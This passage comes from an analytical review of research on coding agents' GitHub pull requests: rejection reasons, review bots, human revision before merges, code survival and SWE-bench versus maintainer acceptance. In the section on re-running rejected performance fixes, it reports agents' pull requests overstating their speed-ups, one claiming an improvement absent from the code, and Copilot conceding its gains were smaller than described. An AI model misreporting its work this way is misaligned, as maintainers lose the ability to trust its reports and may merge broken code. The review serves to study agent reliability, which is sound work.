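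Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that review bots should assist human reviewers and not replace them. That may be good advice, but the merge rates don't show that human review causes more merges, because people choose which pull requests to spend time on. If an operator loses interest in a pull request, a bot that runs automatically will still comment on it. The operator's loss of interest would then explain both why the pull request wasn't merged and why only a bot reviewed it.

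The pull requests in the two groups may also have differed before review. Copilot's were more likely than others to have a bot reviewer, and Copilot had a low merge rate partly because of its abandoned drafts. Some bots comment mainly when they find a problem. GitHub's security scanner commented on 36 of the 98 unmerged pull requests in the bot-only group, and a change with a security warning is probably harder to merge whoever reviews it.

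Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that unhelpful comments from bots contributed to the closures. They searched the comments on the 98 unmerged pull requests for words indicating serious faults, such as crashes, security holes or design problems. In 60.2% of these pull requests, at most 30% of the comments raised such an issue. But they did not report the same measure for the 127 merged pull requests with only bot reviewers, so readers can't tell whether poor comments were any more common on the unmerged ones. They acknowledge among their limitations that correlation does not imply causation.

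A natural experiment provides somewhat better evidence about the effect of review bots. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) used survival analysis to study how review times changed in repositories that adopted Copilot's review bot, which GitHub introduced in February 2025. After adoption, projects reviewed human pull requests more efficiently, but those opened by bot accounts took longer to review and merge. The number of pull requests also rose at first, so maintainers had more to review even if each human pull request took less time.

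The slower reviews are weak evidence about coding agents, because most of the bots in the data were programs that follow fixed rules, for example to update a project's dependencies. Only 13 of the 119 bot accounts belonged to agents, and those accounts opened 1.7% of the pull requests.

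## Why agent pull requests are closed unmerged

The public record often doesn't show why an agent's pull request was closed without being merged. Researchers have read about 2,700 of these closed pull requests, some more than once, to identify the causes. Several teams concluded that most rejections have more to do with how projects work than with faults in the agents' code. But that conclusion depends on what one assumes about the unexplained closures, which are numerous enough to reverse it.

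### How researchers assign a reason

A study of rejection reasons starts with a sample of unmerged pull requests and a codebook, which lists and defines the possible reasons. Two annotators separately read each pull request and pick the reason that fits best, then settle any disagreements.

Claude Code had the fewest closed but unmerged pull requests in AIDev's popular repositories, with 109, so Nakashima and colleagues took all of those and drew 109 at random from each of the other four agents and from human developers. They used a codebook from Watanabe and colleagues, who had adapted it from a study of rejected refactoring, and added a category whenever a stated reason didn't fit.

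Two annotators can agree by luck, especially if one category is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The annotators in Watanabe and colleagues' study chose the same reason for 68.5% of 92 pull requests, with a kappa of only 0.49. Kappa is 1 if annotators always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than by chance. These figures imply that about 39% agreement would be expected by chance. Most of the pull requests had no explanation, so two people who usually choose "unknown" will often match by accident.

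Two annotators in the study by Ehsani and colleagues first coded 50 pull requests, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.55. They then discussed their disagreements, revised the codebook and coded another 50, and kappa for all 100 was 0.91. They split the remaining 500 between them, so most of the labels were not checked by a second person.

A high kappa shows only that two people interpreted the record the same way. Both may see a failed test on a closed pull request and record it as the reason for closure, even though the maintainer had lost interest before the test ran.

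### Seven counts of the reasons

Two of the studies cover only bug fixes in AIDev. Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, sampled 326 of the 2,113 closed but unmerged fixes. Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, sampled 306 of the 1,497 from agents other than Codex. They excluded Codex because its label doesn't show how much Codex contributed to a fix. Qi and colleagues classified all 480 rejections among their performance fixes.

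| Study | Unmerged pull requests coded | No reason found | Overtaken by other work | Technical fault | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watanabe and colleagues | 92, Claude Code only | 64.1% | 12.0% | 4.3% | 0.49 |
| Nakashima and colleagues, agents | 545 | 69.0% | 9.2% | 2.2% | not given |
| Nakashima and colleagues, humans | 109 | 62.4% | 15.6% | 6.4% | not given |
| Ehsani and colleagues | 562 | 40.6% | 25.3% | 23.7% | 0.91 (on 100) |
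| Peralta and colleagues | 353 | 33.1% | not given | 35.7% | 0.90 |
| Alam and colleagues | 326 bug fixes | 8.6% | 22.1% | 38.7% | 0.82 |
| Abujadallah and colleagues | 306 bug fixes, no Codex | 49.3% | 5.9% | 13.4% | 0.61 |
| Qi and colleagues | 480 performance fixes | 61% | 5% | 8% | not given |

The studies use different categories, so the columns combine the nearest equivalents. In the Watanabe and Nakashima studies, a technical fault means a poor design, needless complexity or a bug. In the Ehsani study, it means failed checks (99 pull requests), incorrect code (19) or incomplete code (15). Of the 600 pull requests in the Ehsani sample, 38 had disappeared from GitHub, 228 had no meaningful human involvement, 142 duplicated other work, and 24 proposed features the project didn't want.

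The share of closures with no clear reason ranges from 9% to 69%, a gap far too wide to be sampling error. The two studies of bug fixes show this most clearly because they drew on the same pool. Abujadallah and colleagues found no clear reason for about half of the 1,497 fixes from agents other than Codex. If that is right, at least 35% of all 2,113 fixes had no clear reason, even if every Codex closure had one. But Alam and colleagues found that only 4.0% had no rationale and another 4.6% had no review.

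Nakashima and colleagues relied on the review discussion to identify why pull requests were closed. Alam and colleagues also examined the code, commit history and linked issues, so they could find that another pull request had already fixed the bug even if nobody in the thread mentioned it. The two teams must have had different ideas of what counts as a reason. Using more sources turns up more reasons, but some of these are the annotators' inferences rather than anything a maintainer wrote.

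The sample used by Alam and colleagues contains 18 of the 25 Claude Code fixes in the whole pool, although a random draw would pick about four. In their breakdown by agent, the entries for Codex add up to 108, but the stated total is 91. The overall counts do add up, so I would not rely on anything finer than those.

Abujadallah and colleagues found that the agent itself had broken down in 23 of their 306 cases, for example because its session died or it never produced a commit. In three more cases, it had hit a usage limit. The other codebooks mostly lack a category for agent breakdowns, though some of these failures are visible in Copilot's early drafts.

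### What is specific to agents

Human pull requests are also often closed without explanation. In Nakashima and colleagues' sample, 62.4% of unmerged human pull requests had no explanation, compared with an average of 69.0% across agents. Chance could easily produce a gap of seven points in samples of this size. The agent average counts each agent equally, and weighting agents by their number of unmerged pull requests raises it only to about 72%.

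Nakashima and colleagues report seven rejection categories found only among agent pull requests. Six are reasons: excessive size, no added value, no access to needed information, postponement, needless complexity, and lack of confidence in AI-written code. The seventh, "not sure", covers comments the annotators couldn't interpret.

The seven reasons found only among agent pull requests account for 28 of the 545 in the sample. The human sample had 109 closed pull requests, and only 41 of those had an explanation. Excessive size, one of the two most common of the seven reasons, appeared in eight agent pull requests. If humans submitted oversized pull requests at the same rate, a sample of 109 would still have about a one in five chance of containing none. These results are therefore weak evidence that agents fail in ways people don't.

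Reviewers cited poor design for six of the 109 human pull requests closed unmerged and five of the 545 agent ones. Agents may make fewer design mistakes, or reviewers may be less inclined to explain design objections to an agent. The human pull requests also appear to come from more popular repositories, where someone other than the agent's operator is more likely to be reviewing.

### Closures with a recorded reason

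One agent pull request tried to fix an error in how Orleans, a framework for distributed applications, stores a certain type of data. While it was still open, a separate pull request resolved the issue by improving support for that whole family of types. The agent's code may have been good, but Alam and colleagues classify its fix as "resolved by another pull request", their most common category.

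A project may still use code from a pull request that has been superseded. Ehsani and colleagues illustrate duplicates with a comment explaining that another pull request now combines all the related changes. If the project merged that pull request, it may have included some of the agent's code, even though the original still counts as a rejection.

Agent pull requests can also be closed because they are too large. At Giselle, an open-source AI project, a contributor apologized for the size of an agent pull request, promised to split it into several smaller ones, and closed it. If the smaller ones were later merged, a single task would have produced one rejection and several merges.

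Some pull requests were never meant to be merged. A developer on the STIG Manager project closed one after commenting that it was "Just an experiment to see how copilot would handle this." Others exist only to trigger automated checks. Watanabe and colleagues found five of these among the 92 closed pull requests they read, and excluding them would raise Claude Code's merge rate only from 83.8% to 84.5%.

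In the last example, the pull request was actually faulty. PyTorch, a machine-learning project, closed it after a reviewer complained that Claude Code had extracted some code badly and added invented material, and that the change "breaks the UI".

### How much silent closures could change

Peralta and colleagues classified the reasons for rejection of 353 agent pull requests from repositories with at least 500 stars. In 126, they found a clear failure by the agent, such as failing tests or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work. Another 110 had a workflow reason, such as duplication or inactivity, and 117 had no reason they could identify. They concluded that agent failures were not the main cause of rejection.

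The 117 unexplained cases could contain any number of agent failures:

share due to agent failure = (126 + failures among the 117 unexplained) ÷ 353

The share of rejections caused by agent failure depends on the 117 unexplained closures. It is 35.7% if the agent failed in none of them and 68.8% if it failed in all of them. If they resemble the explained closures, where the agent failed in 126 of 236 cases, the share is 53.4%, which would make agent failure the more common cause. The claim that most rejections are not the agent's fault is true only if the agent failed in no more than 50 of the 117 unexplained cases, or about 43%.

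The range is also very different from one agent to another:

| Agent | Agent failure | Workflow | Unexplained | Lowest share | Share among explained | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 54 | 19 | 40 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 83.2% |
| Devin | 37 | 69 | 47 | 24.2% | 34.9% | 54.9% |
| GitHub Copilot | 19 | 17 | 21 | 33.3% | 52.8% | 70.2% |
| Cursor | 15 | 1 | 6 | 68.2% | 93.8% | 95.5% |
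| Claude Code | 1 | 4 | 3 | 12.5% | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| All five | 126 | 110 | 117 | 35.7% | 53.4% | 68.8% |

Devin accounts for 69 of the 110 workflow closures, probably in large part because of its seven-day inactivity rule. Among the other four agents, failures make up 68.5% of the explained cases. Inactivity also explains little, because it means only that nobody responded. People may not have responded because the change looked poor, because they were busy, or because they never saw it.

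Before sampling, Peralta and colleagues removed pull requests that they classified as having no human comments, including 654 of the 4,274 rejections. If those rejections also count as unexplained, the possible range for the share due to agent failure widens to 30–74%.

Watanabe and colleagues make a similar claim about Claude Code with weaker evidence, writing that most rejections came from the project's context and not from inherent flaws in the code. Only four of the 92 rejected pull requests had a recorded technical fault, but 59 had no explanation, so the share rejected for technical faults could be anywhere from 4% to 68%. Among the 33 with some feedback, it is 12%. They also didn't categorize the reasons for rejecting the 51 human pull requests, so it's impossible to tell whether the pattern is different for Claude Code.

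### What the silent closures might be

Closures with a stated reason are not a random sample of all closures. Operators who dislike what their agent produced can close the pull request without comment, since they have nobody to explain it to. Maintainers have more reason to write something when they turn down someone else's work. Nakashima and colleagues often saw contributors open a pull request and close it themselves the same day without discussion. Some were presumably failed attempts and others experiments.

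One proposal is for future studies to filter out unexplained closures, for example by dropping any pull request that its own author closed within seven days. This rule separates explained from unexplained closures fairly well, scoring 69% on a measure that balances precision and recall. It would save annotators a lot of reading, but it might also remove cases in which an operator looked at bad code and gave up, which would make the agents look better.

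A pull request can also be closed without a clear reason in the record, even after people have worked on it for a long time. One Copilot pull request to Microsoft's Aspire project had extensive discussion, several commits and repeated test runs, but Peralta and colleagues couldn't tell from the record why the project closed it.

*Reviewing Beyond the Change* summarizes a study by Hindi and colleagues (2026) that used a language model to classify rejections. Functional failures dominated among the rejected pull requests with review comments, but most rejected pull requests had no comments on particular lines. People comment on a line mainly when something is wrong with it, so pull requests with comments probably overrepresent functional failures. Each method of finding reasons favours certain ones, which may explain why this result seems to be the opposite of Watanabe's.

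Qi and colleagues compared agent pull requests that were rejected without any human text with those merged without any. Among Copilot's performance fixes, projects rejected 70 and merged 41 in this way. The two groups had equally long descriptions and changes of about the same size. But the repositories that rejected the fixes had a merge rate of 0.45 for other agent pull requests, compared with 0.77 for those that merged them. So a project's general attitude to agents accounts for some of the unexplained rejections.

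The deleted-line share, or the proportion of changed lines that are deletions, was also higher for the silently merged Copilot fixes (0.23) than for the rejected ones (0.13). This share is near zero for a fix that only adds code and about half for one that replaces old code with new. Projects seem to prefer fixes that rewrite existing code over fixes that add caches and helper modules.

Qi and colleagues also showed a Claude model 40 pairs of fixes without saying which had been merged. Each pair had one merged and one rejected fix by the same agent in the same repository. The model judged the merged fix more worth merging in 33 pairs. It often described the rejected fix as adding more machinery. If rejection had nothing to do with the agent's work, the model would have picked the merged fix only about half the time. However, this result is based on one language model's opinion of 40 pairs.

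### Re-running rejected performance fixes

Performance fixes allow a more direct test, because running the code shows whether it got faster. Qi and colleagues sampled 30 rejected fixes whose descriptions reported a measurement. Seven wouldn't run in their setup, because three needed a live database and four required very large builds. For each of the other 23, a Claude agent that didn't know the fix had been rejected built the code with and without the change and ran the same workload three times on each version.

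They counted a claim as reproduced if the fix achieved at least half of the promised improvement:

measured speed-up − 1 ≥ ½ × (claimed speed-up − 1)

A fix described as making something twice as fast had to make it at least 1.5 times as fast to pass. If the description gave no number, the threshold was 1.2 times. Even by these generous standards, only six claims passed. Four fixes helped but fell short of the threshold, and 13 brought no improvement. The median speed-up was only 1.02 times.

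Six of the 13 failures made the code slower. A change to the build tool Rsbuild was supposed to make a function two to seven times as fast, but with 1,000 inputs the new version took two and a half times as long. A fix to Cal.com ran 25% slower and returned half the available time slots for one time zone. In another project, the improvement described in the pull request wasn't in the code.

Of the 23 fixes, ten improved performance at least partially, and two of those broke something else. One of the two sped up a tool that lets AI agents use a web browser, but the tool then found only 1,334 of the 2,000 clickable elements on a test page. So at least 15 of the 23 fixes either didn't improve performance or damaged the program.

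This seriously weakens the view that rejections are mostly about workflow. A fix closed for inactivity, or for no stated reason, may still have failed to work. The share of fixes that brought no improvement, 57%, is also above the level of about 43% at which failed fixes would account for more rejections than workflow in Peralta and colleagues' data.

The results don't show whether rejected fixes fail more often than merged ones, because Qi and colleagues re-ran merged fixes under a different, stricter rule. The rate for rejected fixes is also uncertain. With 23 fixes, chance alone leaves a range of roughly 37% to 74%. Only about a fifth of the rejected fixes came with a measurement, and those may be the ones whose benefits were most likely to be exaggerated. The Claude agent also had to construct its own workload for 16 of the 23, and a small artificial test may not show an improvement that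 matters in production.

It is also unclear whether the faults caused the closures. Reviewers asked for a measurement in only 13 of the 480 rejections. In one, Copilot had cached frequently used data in a graphics extension for the game Skyrim, and a reviewer asked what this would save in practice. Copilot replied that the gains were "much smaller than initially described", and the pull request closed four hours after opening. Most of the other threads don't show whether anyone checked.

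A pull request can have faults that did not cause its closure. For example, a maintainer may close a broken fix only because it is old. "Inactivity" is then the correct reason for the closure, but it does not mean that the agent did its job.

### Refusals because an AI wrote the code

People very rarely give AI authorship as the reason for closing a pull request. Nakashima and colleagues found one case among 545 closures, in which the owner of a Swift database library criticized a Claude Code change and attached the public label "SLOP", a common term for low-quality AI output. Watanabe and colleagues also found one, among 92, in which the contributor withdrew the pull request because they couldn't vouch for Claude's output. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) also has a category for distrust of AI-written code, but its largest category is again closure without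 feedback, at 38.8%.

Projects can also have legal requirements that an agent can't meet on its own. Ehsani and colleagues attribute four closures to licensing, including some where the project required a signed contributor agreement.

These are minimum counts, because a maintainer who closes every agent pull request on sight leaves no explanation for researchers to categorize. In Qi and colleagues' data, repositories that had never merged anything from the submitting agent rejected 22 performance fixes from Copilot or Devin within a day and without comment. Some of these may be refusals to accept any agent's work, and others may be rejections of weak changes.

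Written rules on AI-generated contributions have appeared only recently. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, searched the 2,000 most popular active repositories on GitHub and found such rules in 245, about 12%. They also included the policies of 36 well-known projects and organizations, for a total of 281.

Of these policies, 83.3% permit or encourage AI for code and 14.9% forbid it. But 67.3% require substantial human involvement, such as reviewing, understanding or testing the change, and 48.8% require contributors to disclose that they used AI. An agent pull request that its operator never read would therefore break the rules of many projects that allow AI.

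Some policies also specify how projects handle unwanted contributions. Hora and colleagues counted 188 such measures. Almost half involve closing pull requests aggressively, a fifth ban users, and 14% rule out fully autonomous agents. Some projects limit how many pull requests a person can open, and some publicly name offenders, much as the owner of the Swift library did.

The earlier *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora, 2026) found 118 policies in 1,000 popular repositories, and 78% of those policies allowed AI-assisted contributions. Hora and colleagues take the increase to 83.3% in the later study as a sign that projects aren't becoming more restrictive. They may be right, but the later study also covers less popular repositories and searches an additional type of file, so the two percentages don't track the same projects over time.

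Policies like these probably explain few of the closures in the table above, because nearly all of those closures are from 2025, while 84 of the 92 files devoted entirely to AI policy that Hora and colleagues tracked date from 2026. Policies could matter much more in later data. They could also make agent pull requests harder to find, because researchers rely on traces such as the co-author line that certain agents add by default, and some projects now forbid that line.

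## How much human revision a merge conceals, and what happens to the code afterwards

A merged pull request counts as a success in the merge rate whether the project accepted the agent's code unchanged or a developer rewrote half of it first. It still counts if somebody deletes the code a week later. The commits added before a merge show some of the revision, and the later history of the same lines shows how long the code lasted.

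### Commits added before the merge

Watanabe and colleagues treated a merged pull request as unrevised if it contained only one commit. Of the merged pull requests, 261 of Claude Code's 475 (54.9%) were unrevised, compared with 302 of the 516 human ones (58.5%), a difference that could be due to chance. Each group had 567 decided pull requests in total. Counting only unrevised merges lowers Claude Code's merge rate from 83.8% to 46.0%, compared with 53.3% for the human pull requests.

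The revisions were often substantial. In the median revised Claude Code pull request, later commits changed 94 lines for every 100 in the first commit. The figure for human pull requests was 121.

Bug fixes were the most common type of revision, appearing in 47.7% of the 214 revised Claude Code pull requests, followed by changes to documentation (29.0%), structure (27.1%) and style (23.4%). A pull request could have more than one type. In one case, the agent's code only gave a warning when a file operation failed, and a later commit made the failure stop the program. In another, somebody removed a section of the installation guide that the code change had made obsolete. These percentages are rough, since the two annotators initially agreed on only 64.1% of the labels. Watanabe and colleagues also didn't classify revisions to human pull requests by type, so their data can't show whether Claude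 Code's first attempts needed more bug fixes than people's.

The paper describes the revisions as human work, but Claude had signed at least one of the later commits in 88 of the 214 revised pull requests. The revisions in the other 126, or 27% of all merged Claude Code pull requests, show no sign of the agent. Claude may still have written some of those revisions, because users can turn the signature off. A signed commit usually also involved a person, who noticed a problem and told Claude to fix it.

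Counting commits can also understate or overstate human revision. A developer who corrects the agent's code before opening the pull request leaves no trace of the correction. A pull request that already had three commits when it opened seems to count as revised, even if nobody changed it afterwards.

### Revisions that involved a reviewer

Peralta and colleagues read 364 merged agent pull requests from repositories with at least 500 stars and checked whether a reviewer had visibly helped to change the code.

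| Agent | Merged pull requests read | Agent revised after feedback | Reviewer added commits | No visible exchange | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 167 | 0 | 1 | 165 | 1 |
| Devin | 107 | 14 | 11 | 74 | 8 |
| GitHub Copilot | 49 | 13 | 16 | 11 | 9 |
| Cursor | 33 | 1 | 0 | 30 | 2 |
| Claude Code | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| All five | 364 | 28 | 28 | 288 | 20 |

The agent revised its code after a reviewer's feedback in 7.7% of the pull requests, and reviewers added their own commits in another 7.7%. No exchange was visible in 79.1%, and the record was unclear in 5.5%.

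The 15.4% depends heavily on Codex, which supplied 46% of the sample but only one of the 56 cases. Without Codex, the share is 27.9%. For Copilot, it is 29 of 49. Copilot's code didn't necessarily need more work, because Copilot takes requests for revision on the pull request itself, while a Codex operator can ask for changes before opening one. Claude Code's zero out of eight is also weak evidence. Even if reviewers helped revise a quarter of its merged pull requests, a sample of eight would have a one-in-ten chance of including none of them.

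### Why 45% and 15% can both be right

Watanabe and colleagues' figure of 45% covers any later commit, whoever made it and for whatever reason, while Peralta and colleagues' 15% covers only cases in which a reviewer visibly took part. Suppose an operator opens a Claude Code pull request, finds that the program crashes, pushes a fix and merges. Watanabe and colleagues would count this as revised, but Peralta and colleagues would probably put it under "no visible exchange", since nobody gave feedback and no reviewer added a commit. Both percentages would be correct for the same 100 merged pull requests if 45 had later commits and a reviewer took part in 15 of those.

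The samples also differ. One covers only Claude Code pull requests, in repositories with as few as 10 stars and by authors who had already contributed to them. The other covers five agents in much more popular repositories, and nearly half of its pull requests come from Codex.

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) gives a third count, which falls between the other two. It audited 325 merged agent pull requests from AIDev to determine who had written the code, ignoring trivial edits such as spacing changes.

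| Who made the substantive changes | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent alone | 218 | 67.1% |
| The agent and a person | 71 | 21.8% |
| A person alone | 20 | 6.2% |
| Unclear | 16 | 4.9% |

People wrote some or all of the substantive code in 28% of these merged "agent" pull requests. The 6.2% in which the agent contributed nothing of substance still count as agent successes in merge rates.

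The large group with no visible exchange is the hardest to interpret because different histories leave the same record. A maintainer may have read the code closely and found nothing wrong, the operator may have revised it several times in Codex before the pull request existed, or nobody may have looked at it. The Codex change to `wavesurfer.js`, which didn't work, would belong in this group because its operator merged it after four minutes without a comment.

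### Following the code after the merge

A merge shows only that someone accepted the code. Researchers have to look at later commits to find out whether the code was correct and whether it lasted, and several teams began doing so in 2026.

Some of them use survival analysis, as some studies of review time do. Here a line of code "survives" until a later commit changes or deletes it. The usual result is a hazard ratio:

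hazard ratio = rate at which later commits change surviving agent lines ÷ rate at which they change surviving human lines

A ratio of 1 means no difference. If later commits change ten of every 1,000 surviving human lines on a given day, a ratio of 0.8 means they change eight of every 1,000 surviving agent lines.

Rahman and colleagues tested the suspicion that projects merge agent code quickly and soon replace it. They followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 AIDev repositories until the end of 2025, so every line was tracked for at least five months. Agent lines lasted somewhat longer than human lines in the same repository, with a hazard ratio of 0.83 when each pull request counted equally. By the end, later commits had changed 28.0% of the agent lines and 34.5% of the human ones. The two groups did not differ in the first two weeks, when early replacement should be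 clearest.

This is decent evidence against the idea that agents' code is disposable, but it doesn't show that their code was better. A line can stay unchanged because it works, because nobody uses it, or because nobody has found the bug yet. A changed line may have been fine until the project needed something new. The lines counted as agent code also come from pull requests that people often revised before merging. Among the pull requests that the audit attributed to the agent alone, the ratio was 0.89, but there were too few to rule out a difference in either direction.

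In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) examined why later commits changed the code. They followed lines in 182 repositories with sustained agent activity from May 2025 to May 2026, and identified agents' work by each commit's author and signatures. Overall, agent and human lines changed at similar rates (hazard ratio 1.11, a difference well within chance). For corrective changes (bug fixes, security fixes and reverts), the hazard ratio was 1.49 (95% confidence interval 1.05 to 2.12).

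Within 180 days, bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0% of agent-written lines and 2.7% of human-written lines, a small gap in absolute terms. But those lines had all passed whatever review the project gave them, so a merge rate can't account for the extra fixes.

Agents' code also needed relatively more maintenance in projects that often merged without review. For each additional ten percentage points of pull requests merged unreviewed, the hazard ratio of agent to human code rose by about 6%. This is consistent with the concern that some pull requests merged without visible discussion received no scrutiny. The result is fragile, because the confidence interval barely excludes no effect and the six project characteristics that Xia and Miller tested together explain only 6% of the variation between projects. Projects that skip review may also differ in other ways that affect how often their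 code needs fixing.

### Different studies, different verdicts

Published studies disagree on whether agent code lasts. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) reanalyzed the lines of code from their earlier study to find out how much of the disagreement comes from how researchers measured survival. They also describe results from other teams, including Popescu and colleagues, Kraishan, and Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, which this section presents alongside those of the two studies above.

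| Study | What it followed | Agent code compared with human code |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, first study | Lines, for at least five months | Lasted longer |
| Xia and Miller | Lines, for up to 13 months | Lasted about as long, but needed more bug fixes |
| Popescu and colleagues | Lines from each first commit, for up to three weeks | Changed sooner for every agent, by a small amount |
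| Kraishan | The most-changed file of each pull request, for 90 days | Fewer later commits for Claude Code, Copilot and Cursor, and about as many for Codex and Devin |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Pull requests, for 30 days | More often needed a follow-up fix, with odds 1.62 times as high |

Rahman and colleagues varied nine choices, such as how to follow a line when it moves and what to count as a change, and ran 88 analyses of the same code. The choice of what to count once is the easiest to work through. Each line can count once, or each pull request can, or each block of neighbouring lines. For Devin, in a comparison across all the repositories, the three options give these results:

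| What counts once | Devin's hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Each line | 0.90 | 0.43 to 1.89 |
| Each pull request | 1.19 | 0.91 to 1.55 |
| Each block of lines | 1.56 | 1.07 to 2.28 |

Devin's code appears to last slightly longer than human code in the first row and clearly less long in the last. One pull request to the `pdfme` project explains most of this. It added 36,537 lines, 41.7% of all Devin's lines in the data, and later commits changed only 4.8% of them. Across all of Devin's lines the share changed was 21.5%, which implies that it was about 33.4% for the rest:

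0.417 × 4.8% + 0.583 × 33.4% = 21.5%

The human figure was 25.0%. Devin's lines changed less often than human lines with the `pdfme` pull request included (line-based hazard ratio 0.90) and more often with it excluded (1.42), but neither ratio is statistically distinguishable from 1.

Counting lines is a valid way to show what happened to most of the code. A maintainer who wants to know how much trouble the next Devin pull request will cause probably cares more about counts of pull requests, which show what happened to a typical contribution.

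The results also look more certain than they are if an analysis treats lines of code as independent. One commit to the `lingo.dev` project restyled 128 of Devin's lines at once, and such an analysis would count that single formatting decision as 128 pieces of evidence that Devin's code needed changing. For the line-based comparison of Devin with humans, assuming independence makes the confidence interval about 50 times too narrow.

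Rahman and colleagues compared Devin's code with human code across repositories in 22 ways. When they treated lines or other units as independent, 15 of the 22 analyses found that Devin's code changed sooner. When they accounted for code in the same repository tending to change together, only three analyses did, no more than they got by shuffling the labels at random. Comparisons within repositories found no difference, but only 31 repositories had both Devin's code and human code. With so few, the line-based comparison could reliably detect only a difference of about threefold or more.

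The results for the other four agents are more consistent. Of 44 analyses, 24 found that their code lasted longer than human code, 19 found no difference, and one found that it changed sooner. Copilot accounts for most of this advantage. Its lines were about a third less likely to change at any given time than human lines in the same repositories. But the first study couldn't confirm the advantage when it compared code merged in the same repository and month, because few of those groups contained both agent and human pull requests.

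The evidence about bug fixes is less settled. When Rahman and colleagues applied Xia and Miller's approach to their own data, the hazard ratio for corrective changes was 0.68 when keyword rules took priority in identifying fixes and 1.37 when language models did. Neither result is statistically significant. The two methods can label the same commit differently. The `lingo.dev` commit message begins with `fix:`, so the keyword rules label it a correction, but two of the three language models labeled it an improvement to existing code. Xia and Miller's own classifier performed much better against human labels than these keyword rules, so the re-run doesn't overturn their finding, though it does make the 49% difference look less secure.

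### Who changes the merged code

Rahman and colleagues found that people made 87.7% of the later commits that changed code written by agents. They report that Sawada and colleagues found a similar share, about 83%, for the maintenance of files that agents had created. But in the repositories Xia and Miller studied, agents made nearly half of the changes to lines written by agents, and Takerngsaksiri and colleagues attribute 69.6% of follow-up fixes to the agent that wrote the original code.

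Some of the gap comes from commits that a developer made with an agent's help. Rahman and colleagues' main count classifies commits by the account that made them, and when they also count agents' signatures, the human share drops to 83.7%. Differences between the repositories probably explain more of the gap. Xia and Miller required at least ten agent pull requests and three months of agent activity, and followed the code into 2026, so agents were likely doing a larger share of all the work in their repositories.

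Some of these later changes continue earlier work rather than repair it. When Devin changed its own merged code, it typically did so within three days. Rahman and colleagues read 20 of those commits and found that 14 continued the original task or were the next in a series of similar pull requests.

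## Merge decisions compared with passing a benchmark's tests

In mid-2025, the best systems solved more than 70% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 500 SWE-bench tasks that experts had screened for faults. Li and colleagues compared this score with merge rates of 35% for Copilot, 49% for Devin and 64% for Codex, which differ slightly from the rates they report elsewhere in their paper. They concluded that the difference "raises important questions" about whether benchmarks reflect real software work. These percentages are poor evidence of a gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers, though there probably is one.

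### Problems with the 2025 comparison

The benchmark scores and the merge rates come from different systems. The 70% score comes from the best entries on the leaderboard at the time, while AIDev records which agent opened a pull request but not which model the agent was running. Li and colleagues' sample also goes back to December 2024, and the leading models of early 2025 solved only 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified.

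The tasks also differ. Every SWE-bench task requires a code change that makes at least one failing test pass, so the benchmark has no pure documentation tasks. Documentation made up 21.3% of Codex's pull requests in the June sample, and projects merged 88.6% of those, compared with 76.5% of documentation pull requests from humans. Without documentation, Codex's overall merge rate would have been about 59% instead of 65%, so the published comparison understates the gap in this respect.

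The denominator has the opposite effect, because a merge rate over all pull requests counts undecided ones as failures, whereas a benchmark gives a result for every task. Counting only closed pull requests raises Codex's merge rate in the same June sample from below the 70% mark to 75.4%. In the larger sample to August 2025, the rate among closed pull requests was 85.8%, while the best benchmark score at the time was about 75%. This difference does not show that real projects are easier to satisfy than the benchmark's tests.

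Projects merged 76.8% of the human pull requests in the June sample, while the human fix for every SWE-bench task passes the task's tests by design. Dividing each agent's merge rate by the human rate roughly adjusts for this difference and puts Codex at 85% of the human rate, Devin at 64% and Copilot at 50%. Devin and Copilot are still below 70%, but these figures also depend on Copilot's abandoned drafts and Devin's inactivity rule.

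Li and colleagues support their interpretation with a trial in which experienced developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they used AI tools. That trial measured working time, so it doesn't show why projects merged fewer of the agents' pull requests. A direct test would have to evaluate the same patches with both automated tests and maintainer review.

### The same patches, judged by tests and by maintainers

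*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compares merge decisions with benchmark test results. It uses patches that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 wrote for SWE-bench Verified. The patches cover 95 tasks from three Python projects: the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the documentation generator Sphinx and the testing tool pytest.

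Four active maintainers of these projects reviewed 296 agent patches on GitHub, in private copies of the repositories restored to their state at the time of each issue. Of the patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests, and the other 31 seem to be failed patches that METR used for a side check. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes. They also gave their main reason for refusing a patch and estimated how close it was to being mergeable, from 0% to 100%.

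METR didn't tell the maintainers who had written each patch, and mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had really merged years before. The maintainers accepted only about 68% of these. METR therefore reports the agents' results relative to the human ones:

adjusted acceptance rate = share of agent patches accepted ÷ share of merged human patches accepted

If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 34 ÷ 68, or 50%. The benchmark scores don't need this adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

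On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Chance in the sample of patches could hardly produce either figure. Together, the two gaps imply these averages for the five models:

| | Share of all tasks |
|---|---|
| Passed the benchmark's tests | about 58% |
| Accepted by maintainers, adjusted | about 33% |
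| Accepted by maintainers, unadjusted | about 23% |

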